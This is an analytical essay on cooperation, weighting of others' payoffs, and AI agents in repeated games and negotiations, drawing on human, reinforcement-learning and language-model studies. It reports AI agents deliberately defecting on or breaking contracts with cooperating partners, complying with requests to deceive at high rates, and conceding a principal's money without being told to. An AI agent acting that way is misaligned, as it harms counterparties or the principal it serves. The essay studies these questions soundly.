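Most cooperation outside the laboratory happens between people who expect to meet again, which gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate. In *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, Reuben and Suetens separated strategic cooperation, which is aimed at future gain, from non-strategic cooperation by observing what second players did in the last round of a repeated game when the first player was certain to cooperate. They found that most cooperation in the repeated game was strategic.

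The Spanish students behaved similarly. When they played ten rounds with the same partner, between 40% and 60% cooperated until the final round, when cooperation collapsed. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found that the more generous students cooperated more in single-round games but not in repeated ones. Repetition gave the less generous students a reason to act like the more generous ones, so cooperation no longer revealed much about how generous a student was.

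### Empathy for one person at the expense of others

Empathy made people kinder to a defector in the 2001 experiment, but it can also harm a group. In *Empathy-induced altruism*, Batson and Ahmad (2009) cite research showing that concern for one person can lead people to act against the collective good. They add that such concern can sometimes threaten the collective good more than self-interest does.

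A caring person can do more harm than a selfish one. Suppose a doctor has enough medicine to cure either three strangers or one patient whose story has moved her. If she gives that patient a weight of 1 and each stranger a weight of 0.2, she cures the patient, because 1 is more than the strangers' combined 0.6. A selfish doctor has no favorite, so a small bonus for each person cured is enough to get her to treat the three strangers. The same bonus would change the caring doctor's choice only if it outweighed her attachment to the one patient.

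Caring about "your opponent", as the commenter advises, carries the same risk, and it becomes favoritism unless the agent also cares about everyone else.

### Why the evidence can't settle what an agent should value

The experiments show that some people behave as the commenter thought a friend should, at least when they feel empathy, so it is hard to maintain that people cooperate only when they expect to gain from it. The experiments also suggest that people rarely care about a defector unless they have some special reason for sympathy, and that many people who cooperate with cooperators would stop if the other player got ahead of them.

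None of this shows whether a person *should* care about a defector. If the women who felt empathy wanted something different from those who didn't, we can learn from their choices what each group wanted, but not which group was right to want it. Going by the majority in each group wouldn't help, because we would then recommend defection to one group and come close to recommending cooperation to the other.

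The evolutionary models can't settle the question either, because they measure success in material payoffs. The commenter says that a friend should sometimes accept a lower material payoff, so leaving fewer offspring as a result is no objection to this view. Caring sometimes leads to more offspring, but that doesn't justify it. Natural selection favors a λ of 1/3 in the joint project and −1/5 between the rival shops. If being favored by selection justified sympathy between the partners, it would equally justify spite between the shopkeepers.

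Evidence can still correct mistaken predictions. An agent that moves first in a sequential game and hopes its partner will cooperate in return should know that 53% of the students in Zürich planned to defect against a partner who had cooperated. That figure matters to selfish and friendly agents alike, but neither can use it to decide how much the partner's payoff is worth.

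## AI agents that are trained to care or that bargain for someone else

Natural selection shaped how much people care about each other, but the designer of an AI agent can directly choose how much weight it gives to its partner's payoff. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high rewards. To make the agent care about its partner, the designer adds the partner's reward, multiplied by the caring weight λ, to the agent's own reward before the agent learns from it.

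### One caring agent in a stag hunt

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) tested this in a game where two agents get 2 points each if they hunt a stag together. An agent that gathers mushrooms always gets 1 point, and the stag gores any agent that hunts alone.

Suppose a lone hunter gets −2. A selfish agent should hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 3/4 likely to hunt too. For a caring agent with a λ of 1, a 3/8 chance is enough, because staying at home might leave its partner to hunt alone. The caring agent is therefore quicker to start hunting, and a selfish partner soon learns that it does better by hunting too. In the experiments, having one caring agent in a pair helped almost as much as having two.

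The benefit was less reliable in larger groups. When five agents formed a star, with one in the middle dealing with all the others, making the middle agent care helped a great deal. When every agent dealt with every other, a single caring agent had little influence. The agents also did badly in a game where the success of a shared project depended on whichever of the five players put in the least effort, even when all five cared.

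Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner may exploit a caring agent in a social dilemma such as the prisoner's dilemma, and that a selfish agent does better in a stag hunt if its partner can't learn to hunt. They mostly kept λ, the weight an agent puts on its partner's reward, at 1 or below, so that the agent would give up some of its own reward only when its partner gained more.

### Apples and a dirty river

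Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, went well past that limit and added a concern for equality. If w is the weight an agent puts on its own reward, their formula for two agents is

utility = [w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When ρ is 1, this is a weighted average, and the agent makes the same choices as a friend with a λ of (1 − w)/w. As ρ falls, the agent dislikes unequal outcomes more, until it cares only about whoever has less. Wei and colleagues write that an agent ignores inequality when ρ is 0, but this happens when ρ is 1. They set w at 0.3 in their main experiments, which corresponds to a λ of 7/3. With a ρ of 1, the agent would give its partner all of a 10-point prize. With the ρ of 0.2 that they used in the first game, it would keep about 2.6 points.

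In that game, Cleanup, two agents get a point for each apple they pick. Apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning the river earns nothing, so each agent would rather pick apples while the other cleans. An agent can also pay 1 point to take 50 from the other. These are the results for a hard version in which half of all attempts to clean fail:

| Agents | Runs out of 10 in which both cleaned | Joint points per time step |
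|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues' agents | 9 | 0.31 |
| Equal concern (λ = 1) | 0 | 0.18 |
| Averse to inequality, but not altruistic | 2 | 0.14 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0.12 |

The agents with equal concern did better than selfish ones, but in every run one of them did all the cleaning. Their objective was to maximize the total reward, yet they earned less in total than Wei and colleagues' agents because they failed to learn how to achieve it. This is a common difficulty with shared rewards, since an agent that receives credit for everything its partner does can't easily tell which of its own actions helped. The weight that works best in training may therefore differ from the weight a designer thinks the other player deserves.

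In the second game, Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so agents that pick too quickly destroy the orchard. Wei and colleagues' agents together got 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with equal concern and 0.49 for selfish agents. This is weaker evidence than the Cleanup result, because they trained each kind of agent from one random starting point in Harvest and ten in Cleanup.

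They also varied the coefficients. In Cleanup, as w fell from 0.9 towards 0.1, the agents cleaned more and shared the work more evenly. At the lowest values, though, both the work and the rewards became very unequal, as we might expect of agents that care far more about each other than about themselves. Lowering ρ made the agents share the work more evenly without making them do more of it. In Harvest, selfish agents stripped the orchard but altruistic ones didn't. Concern for equality made little difference there, and in groups of five, even a ρ of −10 only partly prevented the damage.

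None of this shows how such agents would treat a selfish opponent, because every agent in a group had the same preferences. Wei and colleagues report that their agents tended not to punish free riders, so a selfish newcomer could probably have kept picking apples while the others cleaned.

### Agents that disagree about fairness

A designer who controls both agents can give them the same idea of fairness. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when two companies train their agents separately and the agents meet only after training.

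Suppose Row and Column get nothing unless they make the same choice. One choice gives Row 4 and Column 1, and the other gives them 2 each. Maximizing the total payoff favors the first choice, while maximizing the lower payoff favors the second. Maximizing the product of their average payoffs favors tossing a coin between the two choices, which gives averages of 3 and 1½. All three rules are impartial, since none of them depends on which player is which, but agents trained on different rules may choose differently and get nothing.

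Stastny and colleagues tested two training methods. One produces a kind of tit-for-tat, in which the agent follows the plan that is best by its own rule of fairness and punishes a partner that departs from it. In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained separately usually cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to do so. In games like the one above, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they followed the same rule of fairness, and much worse if they followed different ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for defection and punished the partner.

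The researchers then gave each agent a *set* of acceptable rules. If its partner seemed to follow a different fair rule, the agent picked again from its own set, and it punished only real defection. Pairs failed to cooperate only when their sets had no rule in common.

An agent with this flexibility, which accepts either of two rules, ends up following the one that is worse for it if its partner accepts only that one. In the example, a flexible Row gives in to a stubborn Column and gets 2 instead of 4, while Column gets 2 instead of 1. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off as fundamental, because whatever makes an agent better at settling disagreements also gives its partners a reason not to compromise.

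Their flexible agent lacks the penalty Yudkowsky recommended. Row could remove Column's incentive to be stubborn by accepting the equal division only half the time, so that Column averages 1 point either way. But if Column's stubbornness is built in, Row then averages 1 point instead of 2. Row's loss from being flexible is also limited, because Row gives in only to rules it already regards as fair and would not accept a demand for everything.

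### Language models that are told to be selfish

Agents may also be able to agree on terms before they play. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with large language models, which can read a description of a game and propose an agreement in words. Its four social dilemmas include a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gives up 1 point by cooperating and the other player gains 2. A player whose weight λ on the other's payoff is above ½ would cooperate.

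Without any way to make agreements or build trust, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and the small open model Qwen3-30B defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, which sets λ to zero. They explained in a footnote that an agent's utility should already include everything it cares about, which is Hanson's rule. The newer models followed the instruction correctly, so their play isn't good evidence that they are indifferent to other players. GPT-4o's cooperation isn't good evidence of kindness either, because the model sometimes identified one move as better whatever the others did and still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

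The models cooperated much more once cooperation could serve their own interests:

| What Tewolde and colleagues added | Share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| New partners each round, with a record of each partner's recent rounds and those of the players it had met | 23% |
| New partners each round, with a record of each partner's recent rounds only | 32% |
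| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can play for those who agree to use it | 70% |
| Contracts that set payments between players for each move | 80% |

The models mostly gave self-interested reasons for cooperating, so they are selfish cooperators like FairBot and PrudentBot, though they rely on contracts instead of proofs. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever model earned more, cooperation rose to at least 90% under repeated play, mediators and contracts. Without any of these, the switching eliminated the more cooperative models.

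### How language models treat defectors

Other studies don't make the models so plainly selfish. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. One kind of partner always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. The other followed an extortion strategy, cooperating just often enough to tempt the model to cooperate more.

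The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. The second figure is surprising whether the models were selfish or cared about their partners. A selfish player usually does best by cooperating with a fixed extorter, and with these payoffs a friend with a λ of 1 would cooperate even with a partner certain to defect. In one explanation, Claude wrote that it was defecting to show that it wouldn't tolerate exploitation and to give its partner a reason to cooperate again. This is close to Yudkowsky's reason for refusing unfair deals, but defecting gained nothing here because the partner was a script that couldn't learn. De Melo and colleagues caution that such explanations may not describe what really produced the choice.

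The models differed more clearly in the last round. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but was less consistent if the reputation was bad.

A fixed caring weight can't explain Claude's choice, even though the choice looks like friendship. An agent needs a λ of at least 2/3 to cooperate in the last round with a partner it expects to cooperate, but only 1/4 with a partner it expects to defect. An agent that cares enough to cooperate with a cooperator should therefore also cooperate with a defector, yet the models generally defected against extorters in the last round. Claude acted more like the people in Nottingham, who rewarded cooperators and refused defectors who were ahead of them.

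Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found the same pattern in a larger study of 25 models. The study included ten games about cooperation, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The standard version had payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Affonso usually told the models that they would play ten rounds.

| Model | Cooperated after the partner cooperated | Cooperated after the partner defected | Cooperated in the last round |
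|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Under 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Not given |

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for itself, because they often keep cooperating when nobody can punish them, but allows that they may not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Their cooperation rate could have dropped to about 57% even if they didn't start defecting against cooperative partners at the end. Some of the fixed strategies they faced always defect, and models that almost never cooperate after a defection would defect against those in every late round. The rates for these models are also rough, since each played each opponent only once in each game.

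Whatever they value, models that cooperate with a defector 4% or 5% of the time don't behave like the commenter's friend, who would cooperate every time with the standard payoffs. Llama 3.3 70B comes closest to the half-friend who cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, but it mostly defected against both.

Even these patterns may not be stable within a model. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds of a prisoner's dilemma a model could see. The same Llama model cooperated in 100% of rounds when it answered without reasoning first. Another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 16% of the time with no history, about half the time with a history of 5 or 10 rounds, and 14% of the time with 80. A person whose behavior changed this much would seem to have no settled attitude to the other player.

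Some models also exploit opponents they expect to cooperate unconditionally. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's reasoning sentence by sentence through a single round of one game. The model gradually became confident that its opponent would always cooperate, and its probability of defecting then rose sharply. PrudentBot would also defect against such an opponent. One round doesn't show how often models do this.

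Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since replaced all of their models in these studies with newer ones, and the older the model, the less we can learn from its cooperation. De Melo and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o on a game in which cooperating is best for the player whatever the partner does. These models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the three later models always did. We can't learn much about kindness from models that often miss a move plainly in their own interest. Older models also varied a great deal in their behavior. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave occasional defections more readily than people do, while GPT-4 defected permanently after a single defection by its partner.

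### Whose money the agent gives away

So far, any points the agents gave up have been their own. An AI agent usually negotiates for a *principal*, the person or organisation it serves, and the points belong to the principal. Accepting the sucker outcome is generous when the commenter's friend is playing its own game, but when it is buying a car for somebody else, that person pays for the generosity.

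Suppose a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for a car and the seller would accept $8,000. Any price in between leaves them $2,000 better off in total, and the price only determines how they share the gain. A buyer's agent that values the seller's dollars as much as the buyer's has no reason to prefer one price to another. Even if it values them half as much, Nash's bargaining rule gives a selfish seller the whole gain, as it did when Row and Column divided 10 units.

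Some evidence suggests that capable models concede a lot when they bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supplies, found that GPT-5.2 as the buyer left more of the gain to the seller than at least one smaller OpenAI model did. It calls GPT-5.2's deals "fairer" and concludes that a company won't necessarily get more for itself by using a more capable model as its buyer.

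The deals don't show that GPT-5.2 cared about the sellers. In the last round of de Melo and colleagues' game, the same model always defected on generous partners, which a caring agent would not do. GPT-5.2 may have aimed for an even split because that is easy to agree on, or it may have conceded too quickly.

Quick concessions alone can lose an agent much of the gain from a deal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up two-thirds of the remaining gain in each round as a buyer. It closed its deals early and kept only 24.3% of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly as a seller and kept 72.6%, but it reached a deal in only 91.7% of its negotiations, the lowest rate for any seller among the leading models. Both models are now out of date, but *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also found that the agents that got the most from each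 deal sometimes held out until talks failed. A principal therefore can't judge an agent's loyalty by how hard it bargains, since an agent that never gives way may lose deals its principal wanted.

Other agents err in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers and suppliers who could break their contracts. The customers matched or beat a carefully designed reference agent, but only by often defecting on cooperating suppliers. According to a preliminary analysis that used a language model to examine their reasoning, 93.6% of these defections were deliberate. One supplier run by Claude Opus 5 deliberately broke its contract when the remaining payments no longer covered its costs.

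These agents were also fairly hard to exploit. When the other side defected immediately, they defected in return in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. Some were slow to react, though. Claude Opus 5, playing a supplier, lost 19.6 units of utility before it stopped dealing with a defector. If Claude had been working for a real supplier, that supplier would have borne the loss.

### Loyalty to the principal

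An *assistance game* makes loyalty part of the agent's goal. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a human and a machine share a single payoff, which is the human's. The machine has to learn what the human wants, partly by observing what she does.

A machine that counts its principal's whole payoff as its own gives the seller's payoff no weight unless its principal does. If the principal cares about the seller, the machine should care by the same amount. The machine may seem like the friend the commenter described, but that friend was supposed to value its *opponent's* payoff, and the machine's opponent is the seller.

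An agent that adds its own concern for the seller to its principal's repeats the mistake of counting the same concern twice. Suppose the buyer gives the seller's money half the weight of her own, so a further $100 off the price is worth $50 to her. Her agent accounts for this, but adds another half to be friendly. It now weighs the seller's money equally with hers, so a lower price has no net value in its calculation. It stops bargaining, although she wants it to continue.

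The argument for loyalty is strong when the principal is entitled to decide. She can tell the agent if she wants to pay extra to help the seller, but if the agent decides for her, it gives away her money without her knowledge. She may also be much poorer than the seller, in which case the agent is helping the wrong person even by its own standards.

However, pure loyalty would make the agent willing to cheat on her behalf. Affonso reports that Köbis and colleagues found AI agents went along with requests to be dishonest 79% to 98% of the time, compared with 42% for human agents. She has no right to defraud the seller, whether she does it herself or has a machine do it for her.

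### What the agent owes the other side

An agent can be honest without giving the seller's payoff any weight. It can follow a rule against lying, as Sen's rule-follower does, and otherwise get the best price it can.

*Used Car Salesbots* (2026), a study of honesty and credulity in bargaining agents, uses a game in which the buyer names a bid and the seller an asking price. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade halfway between the two. If the buyer's agent bids its principal's full limit of $10,000 and the seller asks $9,800, the buyer pays $9,900. The agent could honestly have bid less, say $9,000, because a bid is only an offer. But it would be lying if it claimed that its principal couldn't afford a dollar more. An agent can therefore be both loyal and honest by keeping its principal's limit secret without inventing a false one.

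A rule against lying is also harder to exploit than a weight on the other side's payoff when that side is willing to exaggerate. If the buyer's agent gives the seller's needs any weight at all, the seller can get a higher price by telling a sad story, and can repeat it to every other copy of the agent. The story gains the seller nothing from an agent that refuses to lie but gives the seller's needs no weight.

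Honesty may not be enough, though. An agent could bargain truthfully with someone who is confused or desperate and still leave them with almost nothing. A considerate person wouldn't do that even on someone else's behalf, and most principals wouldn't want their agent to do it either. In such cases an agent can reasonably give the other side some protection that its principal never mentioned. A minimum standard of treatment seems better for this than a λ of 1, because it protects people from serious harm without giving away the principal's money in every ordinary sale.

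The principal may also gain from an agent that treats others well. In de Melo and colleagues' game, two players who cooperate for all 20 rounds get 100 points each. If a partner knows that Claude will cooperate to the end, it can defect in the last round and get 102, leaving Claude's principal with 97. An agent that always defects in the last round can get the 102 itself, as GPT-5.2 did whenever its generous partner was still cooperating. But if the partner expects this, cooperation can unravel from the last round back to the first, leaving both with 60. A principal therefore risks 3 points if its agent is known for cooperating to the end, compared with 40 if the agent is known for defecting at the end.

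To use such a reputation, the principal and her partners need to know how the agent will behave after its next update. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. A company that made this change would have an agent that cooperated about an eighth as often and defected nearly twice as often, and it might not know that its treatment of its partners had changed so much. Affonso writes that the new model would defect 33 times as often, but that figure compares the *cooperation* rates of GPT-4o Mini and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano.
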